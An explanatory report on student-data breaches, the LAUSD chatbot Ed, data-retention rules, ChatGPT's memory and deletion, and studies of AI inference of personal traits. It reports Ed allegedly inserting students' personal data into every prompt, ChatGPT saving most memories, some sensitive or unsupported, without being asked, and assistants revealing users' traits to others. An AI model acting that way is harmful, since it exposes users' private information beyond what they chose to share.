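Official counts are lower because each covers only one place. The Ontario report gives about 5.2 million people across Canada, including 3.86 million in Ontario. The Texas Attorney General counted more than 880,000 Texas schoolchildren and teachers.

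### Why Toronto lost six times as many records as it had students

The Toronto District School Board teaches about 240,000 students a year, according to *Toronto school district says 40 years of student data stolen*. The hacker took 1.49 million student records, but would have taken about 240,000 if the system had held only current students. Roughly five in six of the affected students no longer went to a Toronto school.

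According to the Toronto District School Board's *PowerSchool Cyber Incident*, the system's records on students who attended between September 1985 and August 2017 included names, dates of birth, home addresses, phone numbers, health card numbers and information on Indigenous identity. Records on later students also included medical conditions and principals' notes, some about discipline.

The board says it kept former students' records to answer requests for transcripts. That is a good reason to keep some records. A fifty-year-old applying for a nursing course may have to prove what they studied at school, and the board may have the only record of it.

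But the board also says that the system did not store marks or report cards, so the stolen records could have helped staff find the right person but could not have supplied the transcript. A name, a date of birth and a student number would presumably have been enough to find someone, and a phone number from 1985 would probably have added little. The board collected health card numbers in case a pupil needed urgent medical care during the school day, so it had no use for them once the pupil left. After the theft, it took steps to delete all of them and stopped collecting them.

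Old records are less useful to a thief than new ones. Many of the older health cards have expired, as the board points out, and most people have moved since 1985. But a date of birth never changes, and former students are harder to warn. Ontario's school boards often had no current contact details for them and relied on websites, social media and the press, so someone who left Toronto in 1995 may never have heard about the theft.

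### What the hacker could not take

The hacker used the same method on many schools, so much of the difference in what they lost came from what they had stored. Toronto did not keep social insurance numbers, Canada's equivalent of American social security numbers, in the system, so it lost none. At five other Ontario institutions, administrative staff had entered students' numbers without authorisation. PowerSchool told Global News that more than three quarters of affected customers had lost no social security numbers.

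This comparison is better evidence for data minimisation than a legal argument would be, because not holding data protected people even when passwords, contracts and audits had all failed to protect them.

The age of the records also varied a great deal. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's list of 20 school boards and the education ministry, Peel's student data went back to 1965, while Northeastern Catholic's began in 2020. Nine of the boards have data only from 2015 onwards, which suggests that many of them adopted the software around then rather than deleted older records. Bains still concluded that outdated data would not have been stolen if the boards had destroyed it on a reasonable schedule, and many of them readily agreed that some of it was no longer useful.

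Deleting records on time would not have protected current pupils. Their teachers needed to know about allergies, so only good security could have protected that information.

Keeping less is also the wrong rule for security logs, which record who has used a system. CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated for PowerSchool, found that somebody had used the stolen login in August and September 2024, but could not tell whether they had reached student data. The logs that would have shown this were gone within months, even though PowerSchool's customers had kept pupils' phone numbers for decades.

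### Who was responsible for old records

Ontario's and Alberta's privacy laws for public bodies made the schools responsible for what happened at their supplier. In November 2025, commissioners in both provinces concluded that the schools had failed to protect the data. *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, covers 33 school bodies, none of which had adequate policies for managing suppliers. It makes 22 recommendations, 13 of them to PowerSchool.

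This seems a little hard on the schools where the weak login is concerned. Most Ontario contracts promised them access to PowerSchool's security audits, but the company withheld its 2024 reports until the commissioner intervened. One of those audits did not cover the support portal the hacker used, and neither did a test by outside experts looking for weaknesses. A small rural school board could hardly have discovered the problem for itself.

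The criticism is fairer for old records. A school board can decide without a security expert that it no longer needs the phone number of someone who left in 1990. Yet few of the Ontario institutions' contracts with PowerSchool included a retention schedule, which sets out when to delete each kind of data.

PowerSchool itself has mainly made promises and faced lawsuits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) ended its investigation in July 2025 after the company committed to better monitoring and other safeguards. Texas has sued the company, and in March 2026 an American court allowed claims of negligence and other wrongs to proceed in a class action, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Labaton Keller Sucharow, *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*).

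### What Ed could see and what it passed on

Los Angeles launched Ed, a chatbot represented by an animated sun, in March 2024 as a "personal assistant" for students and families. It was meant to answer questions in several languages about a student's grades and upcoming tests, and to help improve attendance, according to Education Week (2026). It therefore needed access to at least some of each student's academic records. Ed could also tell students what the cafeteria was serving, wake them in the morning and direct them to mental health services, as LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails* describes.

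Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He said that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, the text that software sends to a language model, even when the information was irrelevant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024), he also alleged that other companies received these prompts unnecessarily and that overseas servers processed seven of every eight requests. Both practices would have broken AllHere's contract with the district.

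Such a design can give the model data it does not need. To answer a question about lunch, the model needs to know which school the student attends and what day it is, but not the student's name or grades. If the student asks about a maths mark, the model does need that mark. A chatbot's developers therefore have to apply data minimisation to each request as well as to the database behind it. The developers of an assistant with memory likewise have to decide what the model needs whenever the software adds stored notes to a user's message.

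Whiteley's claims are plausible, but they come from one person, who had recently lost his job. In his favour, he was emailing his concerns to the district and others before AllHere collapsed (Keierleber, 2024, *Whistleblower*). He said nobody at the district replied. Investigators from the district's inspector general later interviewed him (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*), but they do not appear to have published their findings.

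### What happens to the data when a supplier fails

In June 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and the district shut Ed down. The chatbot had run for three months and cost nearly $3 million of a planned $6 million. PACE's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* notes that a district spokesperson would not say how many people had used it, so outsiders can't tell how many students' records were at risk.

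The district said that student data would stay safe whatever happened to AllHere, because the company could not store it outside the United States without permission. This does not address Whiteley's complaint, which was about where servers processed requests, and it leaves out what would happen to any copies inside the country. A contract can require a supplier to delete everything when it ends, but AllHere had hardly anyone left to do it. If Whiteley was right about the prompts, the district would also have had to find out what the other companies had kept.

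AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Bankruptcy can make this problem worse, because a failed company's property normally goes to pay its debts, and its database may be valuable. California bans the sale of student information but makes an exception when another company acquires the whole business and continues to follow the law, so students' records could end up with a company their school never chose. There is no public evidence that this happened to Ed's data.

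Prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud in November 2024. In February 2026, the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, who had championed the chatbot, Ed. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the search was related to the AllHere contract. Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026, according to *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI* (Butcher and Smith, 2026).

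Data minimisation would have left the Los Angeles district with less to worry about after AllHere failed, though it would not have kept the company in business. The district could, for example, have kept the records on its own computers and released only the one mark or date needed to answer a question. Once the district cut the connection, the company would have had little student data to lose or sell.

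### Rules that set an end date

American regulators have begun to treat keeping data too long as a fault in itself. The clearest case is Illuminate Education. Its settlement with three states concerned its poor security, but the FTC's own case, brought in December 2025, also faulted the company for lacking proper retention policies. The FTC's complaint alleged that a hacker had used a former employee's login and spent 13 days in the company's systems unnoticed, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder*. The hacker took backups with the data of 10.1 million students. The backups matter because deleting a record from a live database does not remove it from older copies.

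The proposed order required Illuminate to delete data it did not need for the services schools had bought, and to follow a written schedule for deleting the rest. It lasted ten years and carried no fine. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, a legal commentary, said it read "less like aggressive enforcement and more like a compliance refresher". The FTC then strengthened the order and made it final in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, had asked for stricter limits, and its *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) says the final order includes many of the group's proposals.

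The states' settlement also requires Illuminate to remind school districts to review the student data it stores for them, including whether to keep or delete it, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement* explains. This more modest requirement may prove just as useful as the others, because old records often survive when nobody thinks about them, and a reminder prompts somebody to decide.

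The FTC's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) applies to companies more generally. The old version already let companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it. The new one adds that they may not keep it indefinitely. They must also publish a written policy that states why they collect the data, the business need for keeping it and when they will delete it, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments*. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

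Baker Botts' *Big Changes for Small Users* reports that some critics thought the old wording was enough and feared the new wording would force companies to delete users' data. They have a point about the old wording, since the government had used it against Edmodo for keeping millions of unused accounts. But the government could act only after the accounts had accumulated. A published deadline lets parents see in advance how long a company plans to keep their child's data, and complain if the company misses it.

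In its commentary on the rule, the FTC says that using children's data to train AI requires consent, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A chatbot that stores memories of young children would presumably need a deletion date for those memories too. A separate problem is that deleting a memory from an assistant may not remove all of the data, as ChatGPT's memory illustrates.

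Even so, the rule probably would not have shortened how long an American district kept records like Toronto's. It covers information that companies collect online from children under 13, whereas parents and staff supply much of what is in a student information system. A deadline also doesn't help much if the stated purpose of keeping records is to answer transcript requests, which former students may make at any age.

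Schools can deal with this by setting a separate deletion deadline for each kind of data. A transcript needs a name, a date of birth, courses and marks, and a school could keep those for a lifetime, preferably in an archive that the supplier's support staff cannot reach. It could delete phone numbers, medical notes and emergency contacts soon after the student leaves. One of the Ontario institutions has started to review its data in this way and plans each year to remove what it no longer needs. Owen's school would still have his maths marks when he was fifty, but it could delete the note about his four hours of sleep at the end of term.

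## ChatGPT's memory: how it is written, what it holds and what deletion removes

A school can set a deletion date for a note only if it knows where the note is stored, which is harder to know with ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. If Owen tells ChatGPT that he sleeps four hours a night, the remark stays in that chat, but it may also appear in a saved memory and in a summary that a background process writes from many chats. OpenAI has a different deletion rule for each of the three.

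### One trip in three memory systems

OpenAI has released three versions of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, April 2025 and June 2026. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the third version, explains how they differ with the example of a trip to Singapore.

In the 2024 version, if a user wrote "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", the model saved a memory about the trip for use in later chats. The memory stayed the same until somebody changed it, so in September it would still have described the trip as upcoming. Memories could also contradict each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle.

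In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that synthesises memories from past chats. A user who had discussed flights and hotels no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember the trip. OpenAI also kept the saved memories, because this first version of dreaming did not work well enough alone.

The June 2026 version is built on dreaming and revises its text as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California wants take-out from somewhere still open. ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning, when it uses an outdated memory, but recommends places near the user's house when it uses the updated one.

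Users of the new version get a page summarizing what ChatGPT has stored about them. The summary is written in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can correct it by typing into a box or highlighting a passage, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again.

Besides the summary, ChatGPT may use past chats, saved memories, files, emails from a connected Gmail account, and custom instructions (standing directions the user has written), depending on the plan and region. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for this material only when it is likely to improve an answer. It may also include a stored detail, such as the user's diet or location, in a web search the user didn't type.

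The stated purpose of ChatGPT's memory has broadened as the system has grown. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) compares how companies have advertised memory. In February 2024, OpenAI said memory "saves you from having to repeat information". In April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a social media post about AI systems that "get to know you over your life". The earlier purpose roughly limits memory to things a person would otherwise have to repeat, while almost any fact about a person would serve the later one. Altman's post is not a legal statement of purpose, but it is as broad as the purposes that inBloom's supporters gave.

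### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested each version on whether ChatGPT recalled facts about the user, followed the user's preferences and allowed for the passage of time. The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported these success rates, though neither gives a 2024 figure for the last test:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
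| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Allowing for time | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, but ChatGPT still failed about one in six recall tests and one in four of those involving time.

The tests also cover only one kind of mistake. In the recall test, the model scores when it correctly uses a relevant fact. OpenAI describes no test of how often ChatGPT brings up a fact where it doesn't belong, or stores a trait that the user never stated.

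The second mistake would be hard to spot, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. A user with a few free days in Singapore asks for an itinerary. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has information from earlier chats that this user enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The answer steers the user away from Singapore's open-air food courts on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have once complained about such seating, or ChatGPT may have inferred the dislike from the preference for quiet dinners, but the user can't tell which from the answer.

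### Who has to switch it on

OpenAI launched dreaming in April 2025, first for Plus and Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, The Decoder reported at the time. Subscribers in those places got it later, according to the news site LatestLY.

In June 2025, free users got a version of memory that draws on recent conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that it was off by default in Europe, where users saw a prompt to turn it on, and that it turned on automatically for users elsewhere who already had memory enabled. These defaults may have determined whether most people had the feature, as a default would have in the University of Michigan's survey. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of Europeans who accepted, which would help show how many people want the feature when asked.

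The 2026 version went to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States on 4 June. OpenAI promised it to free users and other countries within weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level. In July, Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers* found that it was still not available everywhere, and that ChatGPT could not use Gmail or library files for memory in the European Union. According to OpenAI's help page in October, memory features still varied by plan and region, and the company does not appear to have announced that the rollout is complete. Two people with "memory" switched on may therefore have quite different systems. Some users with the new version can go back to the old list of saved memories.

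Other defaults restrict memory more. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history and never add to memory. Since August 2026, they use existing memories only if the user chooses this at the start. In workspaces for healthcare organisations, the new memory is off until an administrator makes it available. Parents who link a teenager's account to their own can manage some of the teenager's memory settings, so Owen's mother might make some of these choices for him.

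For medical records, however, OpenAI loosened the default in September 2026. American adults can connect these records to ChatGPT, and unless they have changed their general settings, ChatGPT can now use newly connected records whenever they are relevant without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive step such as emailing them to someone. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 per cent of users had already chosen this. The new default suits most people, but up to three in ten users had not chosen it, and newcomers who would rather be asked each time now have to find the setting.

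### What 65 people's memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on what ChatGPT stores. It studied records from 80 people who had obtained a copy of their ChatGPT data under the GDPR and then donated it. The researchers searched the records for uses of the "bio" tool, which the model calls to write, change or delete a saved memory, and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

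The researchers recruited keen ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. ChatGPT probably stores fewer memories about occasional users, who may well tell it less about themselves.

Only 84 of the memories, or 4 per cent, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. ChatGPT saved the other 96 per cent on its own initiative. OpenAI's policy let it save useful details without a request, and OpenAI says ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory. But the finding fits poorly with the company's later description of saved memories as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something.

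The researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember", "store" and "save". This search would miss "keep in mind that I don't eat meat", and it may have missed many requests in other languages, since 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in a language other than English. It could also wrongly count "help me save money" as a request. But even if the search had missed four in every five requests, ChatGPT would still have started about 80 per cent of the memories.

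Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the memories by content. It labelled 28 per cent as containing personal data, 7 per cent special-category data and 52 per cent psychological content.

The 28 per cent figure looks low under the GDPR, which counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data. A note in somebody's account nearly always qualifies, so Loomba and Leong compare saved memories to an ordinary database of personal information, which people may have a right to see, correct and delete. The memories labelled as personal data seem to be those with more obvious markers, such as a name, a job or a social background.

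The 7 per cent matters more because OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Health was the most common kind of special-category data, and 35 per cent of participants had some in their memories. Seven per cent of the 2,050 memories is about 144, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to save a memory of any kind. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories that no user had requested.

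That calculation depends on GPT-4o's labels, which are the weakest part of the study. Two of the researchers checked 100 memories by hand. On the legal categories, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74 per cent of the time. As with Wisconsin's dropout warnings, false alarms add up when the thing to detect is rare. If GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the ordinary memories, more than half of the 144 would be mistakes. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that the training works reliably, and OpenAI concedes on its current help page that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if a user shares it.

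Most of the "psychological content" was less intimate than the term suggests. The researchers used a scheme from developmental psychology that covers wishes, intentions, emotions, beliefs and other mental states, and the model's labels agreed with theirs 93 per cent of the time. Nearly three quarters of the memories with psychological content recorded a wish, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. One memory in another category recorded that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Emotions appeared in about 7 per cent of all memories, and some of those were very personal. One recorded that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family. Others recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, or that marijuana helped someone slow down.

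### Whether the memories were accurate

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories mostly reflect what users said, and report that 84 per cent are directly grounded in users' own words. That figure is fairly weak evidence because it is based on how many of the words in a memory occur anywhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47 per cent.

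In a second, more informative test, the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from the user's history. It classified 77 per cent as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. On a sample of 50, its classifications largely matched the researchers' own.

Some of the apparently unsupported memories may have been correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that the judging model could not access. But the history in this test also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one.

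Weakly supported and unsupported memories together made up 9 per cent of the total, or nearly three for each person who had any. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That guess is probably right, and a mistake would only lead to poor music recommendations. But the same kind of inference could turn a question about insomnia into a note that the user has insomnia, when he might be asking on behalf of his father.

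These findings concern saved memories, the oldest of OpenAI's three systems. The 96 per cent figure has no real equivalent in the 2026 version, where the background process writes without waiting for a request. Accuracy may be better or worse in that version. Dreaming can correct outdated memories, but it also combines many chats into one text, which gives it more chances to connect unrelated things. No comparable outside audit of the new system seems to exist.

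### What deletion removes

To remove one remembered fact under OpenAI's instructions, Owen would have to delete the saved memory about his sleep and the chat in which he first mentioned it. He would then have to check the summary, his other chats (including archived ones), his files and any connected apps.

The table combines the rules from OpenAI's help pages, including *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The rule for whole accounts comes from a 2025 OpenAI statement.

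| What the user does | What goes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Archives a chat | Nothing | The whole chat |
| Deletes a chat | The chat, from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | A saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
| Deletes a saved memory | The memory, which ChatGPT stops using | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Most later mentions | The information and its source |
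| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Deletes the account | Its chats, from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Anything OpenAI must keep for legal or security reasons |

The legal and security exceptions apply to single chats too. OpenAI may also keep a chat if it has already removed the details that link the chat to the user.

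Deleting a chat may leave behind the memory saved from it, which is the part that affects later answers. If a user clears the memory summary but keeps the chats, the background process can use them to write the summary again. OpenAI says this can also happen when users turn memory off and later turn it back on. Connected apps work similarly. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading more emails, but OpenAI notes that chats that already used emails stay in the account.

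"Don't mention this again" could mislead people more than any of the other options. It reduces mentions without deleting anything, so ChatGPT could in principle still use the information, while the user loses the most obvious sign that it is still stored.

Even when memory is turned off, OpenAI may make limited use of context from past conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. There is a good case for this exception if, for example, someone has talked about suicide.

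### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, at the request of The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing the company. This account relies on OpenAI's side of the dispute, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which calls the lawsuit baseless and the demand an overreach. OpenAI said the newspaper was speculating that the chats might contain something to support its case. But courts need evidence to be preserved until they can decide whether it matters, and deleting chats after 30 days would have destroyed much of it.

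The order covered consumers on free and paid plans, small business teams, and most software developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover large organisations or universities with their own ChatGPT workspaces. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some data from that April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could see the stored data, and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper or the court at that time.

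Toronto's schools had decades of old records exposed partly because nobody had decided to delete them. In ChatGPT's case, users had chosen to delete their chats and OpenAI was willing to do so, but the chats were still kept. Developers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their prompts.

This is a reason to tell an assistant less. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords questions to reveal less about the person asking, but most people will have to decide for themselves what to type.

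### How Claude and Gemini differ

Claude, made by Anthropic, also keeps a summary that users can read and edit, and has offered it on its free plan since March 2026. Notebookcheck calls it the most transparent of the three. When a user deletes a conversation in Claude, its contents also disappear from the summary, so the user does not have to find each copy. This is closer to how most people probably expect deletion to work.

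Google's Gemini stores preferences that adults with a personal account tell it. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, can look through a user's Gmail, documents, photos and maps, which Notebookcheck considers the broadest access of the three. Google does not offer this feature in the European Union, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Deleting Gemini's notes about a trip would presumably do little if Gemini can still read the hotel booking in the user's email.

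Since March 2026, Google has also offered a tool that imports memories into Gemini from another assistant. As Gaertner describes it, Gemini supplies a prompt that the user pastes into the other assistant. The user then pastes the reply into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". In Google's demonstration, the reply is headed "User Onboarding Memory Log" and is described in its own text as "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories.

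Moving memories makes it easier to leave a company, which gives companies a reason to treat users well. Users also see the whole text before they add it, which is one of the best times to spot mistakes. But the import is a copy, so the old company keeps the original until the user deletes it there. The text also arrives without the chats it came from, so if it includes "User likes Nirvana", nobody at the new company can trace that back to a request for similar bands. Gaertner objects that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The audit suggests that this overstates the problem for ChatGPT's saved memories, most of which repeated or paraphrased the user.

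### Whether an editable summary gives real control

ChatGPT's new summary is better than what students had in several of the school cases. Pupils in Wisconsin could not dispute a red label they had never seen, whereas a ChatGPT user who finds a mistake can correct it in a sentence. The summary is also easier to read than a long list of saved memories, and even a complete list gives people little control if they never read it. OpenAI says the old system depended on users to manage updates, and the contradictions it describes suggest that many did not.

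But OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually, or that are "unsuitable for the summary". A "Sources" button under some answers lists chats, memories and files that contributed to the answer, but it may not show every factor.

OpenAI does not define "unsuitable", and the word could cover sensitive guesses about a person's health or state of mind. A user would want to check those far more than a missing preference for short paragraphs, which does no harm. If ChatGPT inferred that Owen was "anxious" and left it out of his summary, he could not correct it as he could a listed detail like "sleeps four hours", and it might still affect the advice he gets.

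Each of Owen's remaining options has a drawback. He can turn memory off, but then he has to explain himself again in every chat. Where OpenAI still offers it, he can return to the old list, which shows each saved memory separately but goes out of date. He can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about him, but he can't tell whether the answer is complete.

European law might help users see more of what ChatGPT has stored about them. Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correct it. That right is of little use to someone who does not know what a company has inferred. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study got records from OpenAI detailed enough to find each saved memory and the message that triggered it. If such records also included everything the background process had written, users or researchers could compare them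 with the summary and see what OpenAI leaves out.

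## Experiments on inference: what data minimisation cannot prevent

If ChatGPT users cannot see everything the system has inferred about them, one remedy is to store less data. Storing less protected people in the PowerSchool theft, but it works less well against inference, because software can often deduce a missing fact from the facts that remain.

Deleting a trait, such as diabetes, from a person's record does not change the probability of that trait given the rest of the record. The deletion hides the trait only if that probability is close to the share of people in general who have it. In Wisconsin, deleting race from the dropout model would have hidden little, because a pupil's school often revealed their race.

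*Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and colleagues, was an early demonstration that language models could infer traits such as age, location and income from text in which the writers had not stated them. Its experiments on conversations used a chatbot designed to extract such traits. Experiments published in 2026 tested ordinary, helpful assistants instead.

### How three remarks can reveal an illness

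In an invented example, a user asks an assistant how much carbohydrate a restaurant's pasta contains. A week later the user asks for a hotel room with a fridge, and after that for a carton of juice small enough to fit in a running belt. The user never mentions health. But people with type 1 diabetes count carbohydrates, keep insulin cool and carry sugar in case their blood sugar falls, so they are more likely than others to make each of these requests.

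The table starts with 100,000 people, 500 of whom have type 1 diabetes. After each remark, it shows how many people have made all the remarks so far. It assumes that people with diabetes are 10 times as likely as others to ask about the pasta, 4 times as likely to want the fridge and 20 times as likely to want the juice.

| Remarks so far | With diabetes | Without diabetes | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
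| None | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Pasta | 300 | 5,970 | 5% |
| Pasta and fridge | 120 | 597 | 17% |
| Pasta, fridge and juice | 48 | 12 | 80% |

Deleting a field labelled "diabetes" would change none of these numbers. Deleting a remark would help, but the user would have to know which one matters. Removing the remark about the juice lowers the chance to 17 per cent, while removing the one about the fridge lowers it only to 50 per cent.

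The inference can also be wrong. Of the 60 people who made all three remarks, 12 do not have diabetes. The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the remarks are otherwise unrelated, and a runner on a diet might well ask about both pasta and juice.

### How an assistant with memory draws out more

What users say depends partly on what the assistant says. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested whether an assistant that consults its memory leads people to reveal more. The study used 300 simulated users, each with 24 traits taken from one respondent to an American census survey, including age, income, disability and health insurance. One language model played the users and four others played the assistant.

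Each user brought the assistant 80 requests, one per session, and the assistant's model summarised every session. In one version the assistant could read the earlier summaries during later sessions, and in the other it could not. The model then read all the summaries from a run and guessed the user's traits. Both versions produced the same kind of record, so a difference in the guesses would show that reading the memory had changed the conversations.

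After 80 sessions, the guesses were right for an average of 59.3 per cent of traits with memory and 53.3 per cent without. Some traits are easy to guess, since most Americans have never served in the military, for example, so the gap between the two figures matters more than their level. The gap generally grew over the sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, read the same summaries and got 66.3 per cent right with memory and 58.5 per cent without.

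Kaneko and colleagues attribute the gap to a feedback loop. In one of their simulations, a user mentioned changing shifts and the assistant recorded it. In a later session, the assistant assumed the user worked shifts, and the user agreed and added a detail, which went into the next summary.

The timing supports this explanation. In the opening message of a session, before the assistant had replied, users stated a trait about equally often with and without memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5 per cent of the time with memory and 12.1 per cent without.

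The researchers also chose some traits at random and removed every mention of them from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. Users stated 37 of every 1,000 of these traits for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 traits left alone. That drop was 2.3 times as large as it would have been if each mention affected only the user's next message.

Users could not easily escape the loop, because correcting a wrong guess reveals the truth and ignoring it leaves the error in place. About a third of the wrong values that the assistant carried forward reappeared in the next round of guesses.

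Refusing to discuss a trait could also reveal it. In runs where a filter stopped users from stating their traits, uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the accuracy of the model's guesses rose from 27 to 41 per cent for uninsured users and fell from 90 to 71 per cent for insured users. The model seems to have treated refusal as a sign of having no insurance. However, the simulated users chose when to refuse, so this is a correlation, and real people may be sensitive about different things.

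A small pilot with eight real people suggests the same. Kaneko and colleagues asked them not to state any of eight traits, and switched the assistant's memory on or off every five sessions. After 30 sessions, the model had correctly guessed between three and six of each person's traits. For all eight people, more of the correct guesses first appeared while memory was on than while it was off. For seven of them, the correct guesses included at least one trait they could not remember stating. A pilot this small can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

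### Why restraining the assistant worked better than filtering the user

Kaneko and colleagues then compared ways to weaken the loop, using two of the four assistant models. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness with the current request and for continuity with earlier sessions.

| Version | Traits guessed correctly | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
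| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, blocking messages that state a trait | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, also blocking messages that hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, anonymising the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, anonymising the stored summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, instructing the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The strictest filter protected users' traits best, but it made the assistant no better than one without memory. If users cannot hint that they have children, the assistant cannot give advice that suits a family, and it has nothing to draw on in the next session. The filter was also unrealistically good, because it knew the user's true traits and could reject a message as often as necessary.

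The instruction in the last row let the assistant use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred, but barred it from stating, assuming or asking the user to confirm a personal trait unless the user had raised that trait in the current conversation. This removed the extra exposure that memory had caused and kept most of the benefit.

The continuity scores somewhat overstate the loss from filtering, because the scale rewards replies that build on earlier sessions, which an assistant without memory can hardly do. The helpfulness scores do not have this problem, and they are also higher with the instruction.

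But the instruction reduced exposure only to the level without memory, where the model still guessed about half the traits. It stops the assistant from prompting users to reveal more but does nothing about what they reveal unprompted.

### What a stranger can infer from an assistant's reply

An assistant that writes emails or books hotels can also give other people clues about its user. Huang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *InferPriv* (2026) with ten invented people, ten sensitive traits and ten routine tasks, such as booking a conference hotel. They added three records to a person's stored memories, all about one trait, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a message on that person's behalf, and another model tried to guess the trait from the reply alone.

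The researchers counted only tasks the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the guesses the other model got right when the assistant had no such records. The table shows how often a reply named the trait and how often the other model's top guess was right, with and without an instruction to the assistant not to overshare.

| Assistant model | Named, no instruction | Guessed, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Guessed, with instruction |
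|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

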